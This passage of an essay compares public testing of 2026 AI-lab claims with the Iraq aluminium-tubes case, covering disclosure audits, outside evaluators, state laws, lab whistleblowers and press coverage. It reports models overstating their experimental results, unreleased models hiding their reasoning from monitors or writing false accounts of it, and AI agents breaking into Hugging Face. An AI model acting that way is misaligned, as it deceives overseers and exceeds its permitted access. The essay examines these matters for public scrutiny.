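Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test, in which a model has to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the model had never seen. The human method trains an AI to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

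OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, Sol would have raised it to 53 and Fable to 50.4. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are poor evidence that they can invent one.

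The models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. This is a reason for only mild caution about Anthropic's index, which relies on Claude's account of Claude's work, because working out from records who did a task is different from judging whether one's own experiment succeeded.

In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) had reported a related test. Kapoor and colleagues based their view that AI is much weaker at open-ended work on this test. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not published, so that the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. The same kinds of failure appeared when the team repeated the test with another model and a different setup.

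These results are consistent with the 26 percent because they cover different work. Anthropic's index covers everything its researchers do, including much programming and routine experiment, and a person still supervises the tasks that Claude leads. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI without a supervisor on the parts of research that need original ideas and good judgment. A lab could hand most of its tasks to AI and still depend on people for those parts. If those parts limit progress, the 26 percent makes self-improving AI look closer than it is, but if progress depends mainly on running more experiments, the failed inventions matter less.

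One training method and two research questions are also a small sample. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so a failure in July or October may not apply to the models of the following spring.

### Compared with the aluminium tubes

| Claim | Who could test it | How soon | What happened to the result |
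|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges | The Energy Department, later UN inspectors | The department objected within a day, in secret; inspectors reported six months after the claim made the news | The *Washington Post* ran an expert's doubts on page A18; the invasion began 13 days after the inspectors reported |
| Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking | Anthropic's partners and AISI | About a week | Technology writers reported it quickly, and some included its limits |
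| Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research | Nobody outside, directly; METR could see internal records | Three weeks for Epoch AI's related test, seven for METR's assessment | The Associated Press reported METR's estimate, but much of the evidence is secret |

The public could read a qualified test of the Mythos claim after about a week, but waited six months for the inspectors' report on the tubes. The Energy Department's engineers had responded even faster than AISI, but they worked for the government whose case their objections undermined, and they could not publish them. AISI doesn't work for Anthropic, but it needed access to Anthropic's model, and a lab that expected an embarrassing result would have had more reason to refuse access.

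Experts who examined the tubes refuted the claim about them, while AISI largely confirmed the part of Anthropic's claim that it tested. Someone who had learned from Iraq to assume that every alarming official claim is inflated would have been wrong about Mythos.

METR's assessment is closer to the Iraq case, because the company making the claim decided how much of the evidence the public could see. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. But METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, whereas the public estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 included no such list.

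## Disclosure audits: what labs publish and who may test their models

METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its assessment, and what kind. Most outside experts don't know what evidence they haven't seen. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but is giving her own views, writes that a "massive information asymmetry" makes it hard for scientists outside AI companies to contribute to the discussion of safety standards. She thinks companies' public statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

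### Scoring the companies

Since 2023, researchers mostly from Stanford, Princeton and MIT have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each item a company discloses in enough detail. Thirty-four of the items concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The others cover the model itself, including tests of its risks, and what happens once people use it. The researchers ask each company for a report on its practices, and search public documents if it doesn't supply one.

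The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, those two companies disclosed nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, averaging about 39. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

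The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025, partly because of changes in which companies were scored and how. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists their scores as 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average is about 49, which removes roughly half of the drop. The researchers had also made several items harder to satisfy. Much of the 2024 rise came from information that companies first published in their reports to the index. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write such a report, compared with only 30 percent in 2025. The scores therefore partly measure companies' willingness to report to the index.

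Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but it stopped in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic's fell by only 5 even though it didn't submit a report.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points on basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

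The companies published far more about tests of their models' capabilities and dangers, but usually without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so neither sceptics nor their critics can check whether a model had already seen the answers.

The total score is a poor guide to the debate about AI risk, because an item on energy use counts as much as one on outside testing. IBM, which scored 95, also doesn't build the most capable models. The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true.

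### Testing without permission

Anyone can pay to use a released model, and many outside tests need nothing more. But companies' terms of use forbid much of what a safety tester has to do, such as trying to get a model to give dangerous instructions. Longpre and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers avoid this work, or don't publish it, because they fear a company will close their accounts or sue them. Some companies give researchers special access, but the companies choose who gets it.

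Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Many software companies already make a similar promise to security researchers. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so they suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet testers. They also suggested that companies give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Several of them also work on the transparency index, which means they measure the companies' secrecy while campaigning against it.

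Permission to test a model doesn't help researchers who can't afford the experiment. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that industry built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. Cost is less of a problem for testing finished models. A typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network cost less than $200, which most universities could afford, although building the network took AISI months. But to find out whether a training method makes large models deceptive, a researcher has to train large models with and without it. Few universities, if any, could do this with a model as large as the labs' best. Outsiders can therefore dispute claims about a model's behavior much more easily than claims about what causes that behavior.

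### Testing by invitation

Other tests require the company's help, as AISI's early tests of Mythos did, and Anthropic alone decides who sees its internal records.

Anthropic's terms for METR changed in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the old terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact their review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But readers can't know about a review that a company has blocked, so the published ones may give too favourable a picture of how companies use a veto.

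On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six members, that they can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company cannot veto their risk analysis. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything because some information would help malicious users and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

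In November METR used its greater access to dispute part of Anthropic's assessment of its July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Publishing such findings lets outsiders see whether a company ignores them.

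Readers still have to trust METR's judgment where they can't see the evidence. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress without the trend lines, then with different groups of models. One version suggested a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration. Outsiders couldn't properly test this explanation because METR was allowed to share so little of the underlying data.

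Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that others can check their work. If METR published only its conclusions, nobody could tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and a company could hire whichever evaluator was most agreeable. She also argues that outside scientists have different incentives from company employees, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress. She admits that evaluators can't publish everything. In its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR described its methods but didn't release its prompts or code.

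### Models that only employees can use

A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. If it keeps the model for its own staff, outsiders may have no system card to read and no access to the model.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models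 inside the companies permanently.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson is right, because a company's staff can give an internal model access to valuable computers and let it help build its successor. The break-in at Hugging Face involved unreleased models.

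Outsiders can check the claim that Anthropic has an extraordinarily capable model without relying on anonymous sources. One of the company's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open since 1859, and anyone with a suitable computer can verify the proof without seeing the model. The claims about control still depend on anonymous sources, because there is no equivalent of a proof that a model lied to its monitors. Outsiders would need the test records to judge how often that had happened.

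The article's more than two dozen sources can't show how common the worry is, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. "Many" could mean a small fraction of the staff at two large companies. The article is good evidence of a serious argument inside those companies but weak evidence of which side is right.

### Thirteen points on a chart

Two days before the Axios article, OpenAI published a measurement it had kept private for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a better predictor has a lower loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where the company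 stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss.

METR took two days to find that the pretraining loss in OpenAI's data had begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out its unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, a model that typically gave the correct next piece of text a 50 percent chance would reach about 51 percent after a year at the old pace and 58 percent at the new one.

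Because the figures were public, other people could dispute what they meant. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) objected that METR had left out the most ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, it benefited from two years of research at once. Some of the data fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If pretraining had stalled, "seven times as fast" compares a period of catching up with an unusually slow one. The pace should then soon drop, whereas a lasting acceleration would continue well into 2027.

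The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI had measured it. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, so nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement. After GPT-4, it also changed how its models divide text into pieces, and some readers wondered whether it had corrected for this.

On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said he was responding in kind and noted that labs rarely share such data. He also explained that the measure doesn't cover the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and behave as assistants. A company that had agreed to a limit on loss could still make its models much more capable at that stage.

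The next day, METR noted that two general indexes of AI ability don't show the sudden change that appears in OpenAI's loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesized that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The lack of a break in those indexes is a good reason not to treat the sevenfold figure as the speed of AI progress in general.

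Within two weeks, one release of data led to a striking claim, a plausible rival explanation, comparable data from a competitor and a second look by those who had made the claim. This did not settle the question, but nobody could have asked it without the data. The debate also depended on Pachocki's decision to accept a commercial cost that often keeps companies silent in formal models of disclosure.

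### What the law will make public

Several American states no longer leave all such decisions to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why.

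SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, though the public learns little about them. A developer has to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it finds in its own use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymous yearly summary of the incidents, which may show that something went wrong without showing where. (SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only other way for such information to get out.)

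From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is a small sum for such companies, so embarrassment and the threat of further action will probably influence them more than the fine.

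Neither law requires companies to let independent experts check what they have published. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. That is a long wait, given that AI models went from failing AISI's hardest test to solving it in a few months. How much outsiders benefit will depend on how much of each audit they can read.

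Several of the companies also made promises to the federal government when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). Anthropic says one of the pledges is to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to publish the findings. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

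### The government's own secrets

The federal government also has a framework for testing frontier models before release, which it has kept secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalized it in August without publishing it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued.

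In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the names of the "trusted partners" involved, and the terms on which companies take part in a related information clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, including the seven-page framework. Among other reasons, they cited the exemptions for classified information and internal government deliberations.

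There may be good reason to keep some test methods secret, since a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to pass, but that hardly explains why the public can't know the legal basis for the tests or who helps to run them. If the government announces that a model is safe, or too dangerous to release, outside experts won't know what standard it applied. A company that disagreed would know more, but it might not want to dispute the finding publicly with an agency whose goodwill it needed.

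### Compared with the White House of 2002

No AI company controls the evidence as completely as the Bush administration did. The administration had one set of intelligence agencies and could classify their disagreements. A frontier lab has competitors that build similar models and can check its claims against their own experience. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on AISI's company network, nobody had to rely on Anthropic to know that such models existed. Millions of people also use the labs' products. AISI answers to the British government, so no American company or president can order it to keep quiet.

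Competition between labs exposes exaggerated claims better than it exposes undisclosed information. A lab has good reason to show that a rival's model is less impressive than advertised, but much less reason to complain about undisclosed training data when it doesn't disclose its own. The transparency index found its largest gaps in subjects on which almost no company discloses anything. Foreign evaluators are limited too, because AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company lets it. If the labs began to keep their best models for internal use, the public couldn't test them and evaluators would depend even more on the labs' permission, which would put the labs in a position closer to that of the White House before the Iraq War.

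Officials in 2002 wanted Iraq to look dangerous, but an AI lab may gain from hiding either reassuring or alarming results, so its silence is harder to interpret.

Anthropic's record in 2026 doesn't clearly fit either motive. AISI confirmed much of what the company had claimed about Mythos's hacking, while METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the warning line on automated research sooner than the company's own assessment suggested. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions in November was that the details could help other developers. That reason is compatible with either motive, because it would apply both to evidence that research was speeding up dramatically and to a useful technique unrelated to danger.

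## Insider testimony: what lab employees are free to say

Employees of an AI lab know what it has left out of its system cards. In 2002 the Energy Department's centrifuge engineers had comparable knowledge about the aluminium tubes, but much of it was classified, so they could not lawfully publish it. Reporters had to rely on leaks and on outsiders such as David Albright. Most of what happens inside an AI company is not classified, so employees who talk about it risk their jobs, their shares and a lawsuit, but seldom prison.

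### Shares in exchange for silence

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused when he left that year. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. After journalists reported the practice in May, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the agreement. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares.

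OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements, so former employees who could now call the company reckless might still be barred from describing what had led them to think so.

Companies can also discourage criticism without a contract. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, though outsiders cannot count the papers that staff never submitted.

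### The right to warn

In June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI researchers and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", as VentureBeat reported. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The group wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the group feared were not yet illegal.

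They asked AI companies to:

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body;
- allow open criticism that protects trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request went furthest, since it would leave employees to decide when the other channels had failed.

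Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers alleged recklessness but offered few details. In *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, a critic who had expected a warning about AI complained that the letter was a warning about paperwork. These criticisms are a little unfair, since the signers were protesting that they couldn't give details. But readers could not tell whether a signer was withholding something alarming or had nothing alarming to report, which is the same problem listeners in Dye's model have with a silent company.

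### Opinions without documents

Two years later, many employees gave their opinions openly. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees agreed with him under their own names. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

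A CIA analyst who had publicly attacked the case for war in 2002 could hardly have expected to keep the job. The Anthropic employees also had a far bigger audience than Albright did. Coxon's post got over 115 million views within about a day. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, although congressional leaders showed little urgency.

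These employees gave their conclusions, but not the test records or internal documents that might support them, so nobody can assess their beliefs about extinction, however sincere, without knowing who holds them. In 2002, Knight Ridder's readers got technical objections to the tubes, which any centrifuge engineer could assess without knowing who had raised them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

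Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in posts on X.

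Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies for the investigation, which the company was still writing while the investigation was under way.

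Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and understood that senior people supported the work.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

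OpenAI told NPR that the three fired safety team members had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But the company gave no specifics, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

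The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI allowed. Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared material with outsiders, and Wang opened the message. An outsider would need the policies in force at the time and the messages themselves to judge whether any of this broke the rules, and OpenAI has not published them. Its silence may mean it has a weak case, but employers often say little about dismissals for legal reasons. The three also had good reason to leave out anything that made them look bad.

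Outsiders have had the same problem with earlier dismissals. When OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

When employees don't know which action led to a colleague's dismissal, they may be afraid to do anything similar, even if the dismissal was justified. Korbak and colleagues say this is happening at OpenAI, but they no longer work there and have a grievance, so their account is limited evidence. In November, more than two dozen sources still talked to Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that some people were willing to speak, at least anonymously, but nobody knows how many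 kept quiet.

Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict METR's access. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators. But access may not be enough, because investigators need employees to tell them which records matter. An employee who fears being fired for a helpful message may answer only the exact question METR asks.

### Whom California protects

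California's SB 53 also protects employees who report danger if their work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve an illegal act, which addresses one of the main complaints in the 2024 letter. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

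Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Sayidali and colleagues write of the January dismissal that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, so this rule could matter a great deal.

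SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, the public or independent evaluators such as METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably did the kind of work the law covers, but the conversations that Korbak and Balesni describe were with outside organizations. To use the law, the three would have to show that OpenAI dismissed them for a report they had made to a manager, an official or another person on the law's list. Wang opened an email, which was not a report. SB 53 also does not protect an engineer who has no responsibility for safety but sees something alarming, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal acts to the authorities.

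### Proposals in Congress and New York

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide, including those who report that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. When Coxon's warning spread the following month, the House had only four working days left before the November elections.

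On 9 October, members of both parties introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees (Schakowsky, 2026, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*). The bill isn't specifically about AI, but it might help someone who reported that a lab had deceived its customers about safety. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but he had no legal duty to comply.

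New York's city council is considering a proposal by its speaker, Julie Menin, to give whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company pays after they report a violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). This would reward people for evidence that leads to a penalty rather than for frightening predictions, but it would not help an employee who had found a serious danger that no law prohibits.

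### What Coxon saw and what he predicted

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but strict regulation could reduce their value. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

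Some of what he described came from his work at Anthropic. He said that AI models recognize when people are testing them, and that this is now an everyday fact for people who work with them. Other researchers with access can check that. His prediction that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path depends on much more than he could have seen at Anthropic. An outsider who has read the same published research may be just as qualified to make it.

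Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he worried that it might under pressure. Less than a month later, he told New York's city council that AI companies move fast, break things and fix them later (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since he was describing the industry and had also worked at OpenAI. But anyone relying on the second would need to know which incidents he had in mind.

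One senior Democrat in Congress thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. That is a poor reason to reject the prediction, though it is fair to ask for better evidence than the speaker's former job.

### Which employees speak

Counting the insiders who speak is a bad way to find out what most insiders think. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom expect a catastrophe. If one in five of the worried employees speaks publicly, but only one in a hundred of the others does, the public will hear from 20 people who are worried and 9 who aren't. More than two-thirds of the speakers will be worried, compared with a tenth of the staff.

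Something like this probably happens at real labs. People who already fear AI are more likely to join safety teams, and an employee who thinks the risk is small has little reason to resign over it.

In 2002, government analysts disputed claims that made Iraq look more dangerous than the evidence justified. Lab insiders have mostly warned that AI is more dangerous than the public or their employers acknowledge. If their warnings are right, silencing them would contribute to the opposite failure in the marketplace of ideas, in which the public underestimates a real threat. But Anthropic itself warns about extinction, so its employees who supported Coxon contradicted their employer less directly than the Energy Department's engineers had.

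There are exceptions. Yann LeCun was working for Meta when he argued at the Munk Debate that AI does not pose an existential threat. Staff sent by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave New York's council a reassuring account of their companies' work, though they were speaking for their employers. Coxon himself thought colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing ahead. He was complaining about threat inflation, but the threat he thought was inflated came from rivals rather than from AI.

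None of these people used measurements to refute a specific alarming claim by their own side, as the centrifuge engineers did. An employee who thought Anthropic had exaggerated how much of its research Claude leads would probably need confidential work records to prove it, and proving it might reduce the value of their own shares.

The law gives lab employees ways to report deception. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they exaggerate the danger or play it down. Employees can also tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors about its technology, and may receive part of the penalty if it is large. The commission keeps informants' identities confidential, so the public might not know if a lab employee had already reported a company.

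## Content analysis: does the press test AI claims or repeat them?

Most people learn from the news what AI labs, their employees and their critics claim. Before the Iraq War, reporters passed on many official claims without checking them. Researchers use content analysis to find out whether reporters check AI claims more carefully. They collect a sample of articles, classify each one by fixed rules and count the results. This works well for measuring whom reporters quote and what tone they take. It is harder to tell whether a reporter tested a claim, because someone has to compare the article with the evidence available when it appeared.

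### Before ChatGPT

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets, is a useful early baseline. They found that industry supplied more sources than any other group and that reporters often amplified companies' self-interested claims. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that nearly 60 percent of the articles started from a company's product, initiative or announcement, and that industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. It also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found coverage largely positive.

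Articles in a later American sample were more cautious, but the outlets are too different to show a trend. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded whether each article stressed AI's benefits or its costs, and they generally agreed closely.

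Benefits dominated 46 percent of the articles and costs 37 percent. But the *Wall Street Journal*, the most positive of the three newspapers, supplied almost half the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42 and 40 percent. Few articles made grand promises about AI. More described how it had fallen short of earlier promises, and over half mentioned its technical limits. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

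Articles were much more positive when they cited only people invested in the AI under discussion, such as its developers or sellers.

| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

This doesn't prove that quoting an independent source makes an article more critical. A reporter who already doubts a product has more reason to look for a critic, and a short notice about a product launch may not quote any independent source. Some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. At the *New York Times*, 38 percent of the articles that cited only invested people still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent at the *Wall Street Journal*.

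### After ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription. A program labelled the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Some of this rise may have come from articles mentioning AI more often, which gave the program more sentences to label. But danger-related labels also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all labels, and the share for warnings tripled.

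Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Part of the increase came from specific worries, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. An expert can check whether chatbots help people cheat, but a sentence that only mentions "the dangers of AI" contains no specific claim to rebut.

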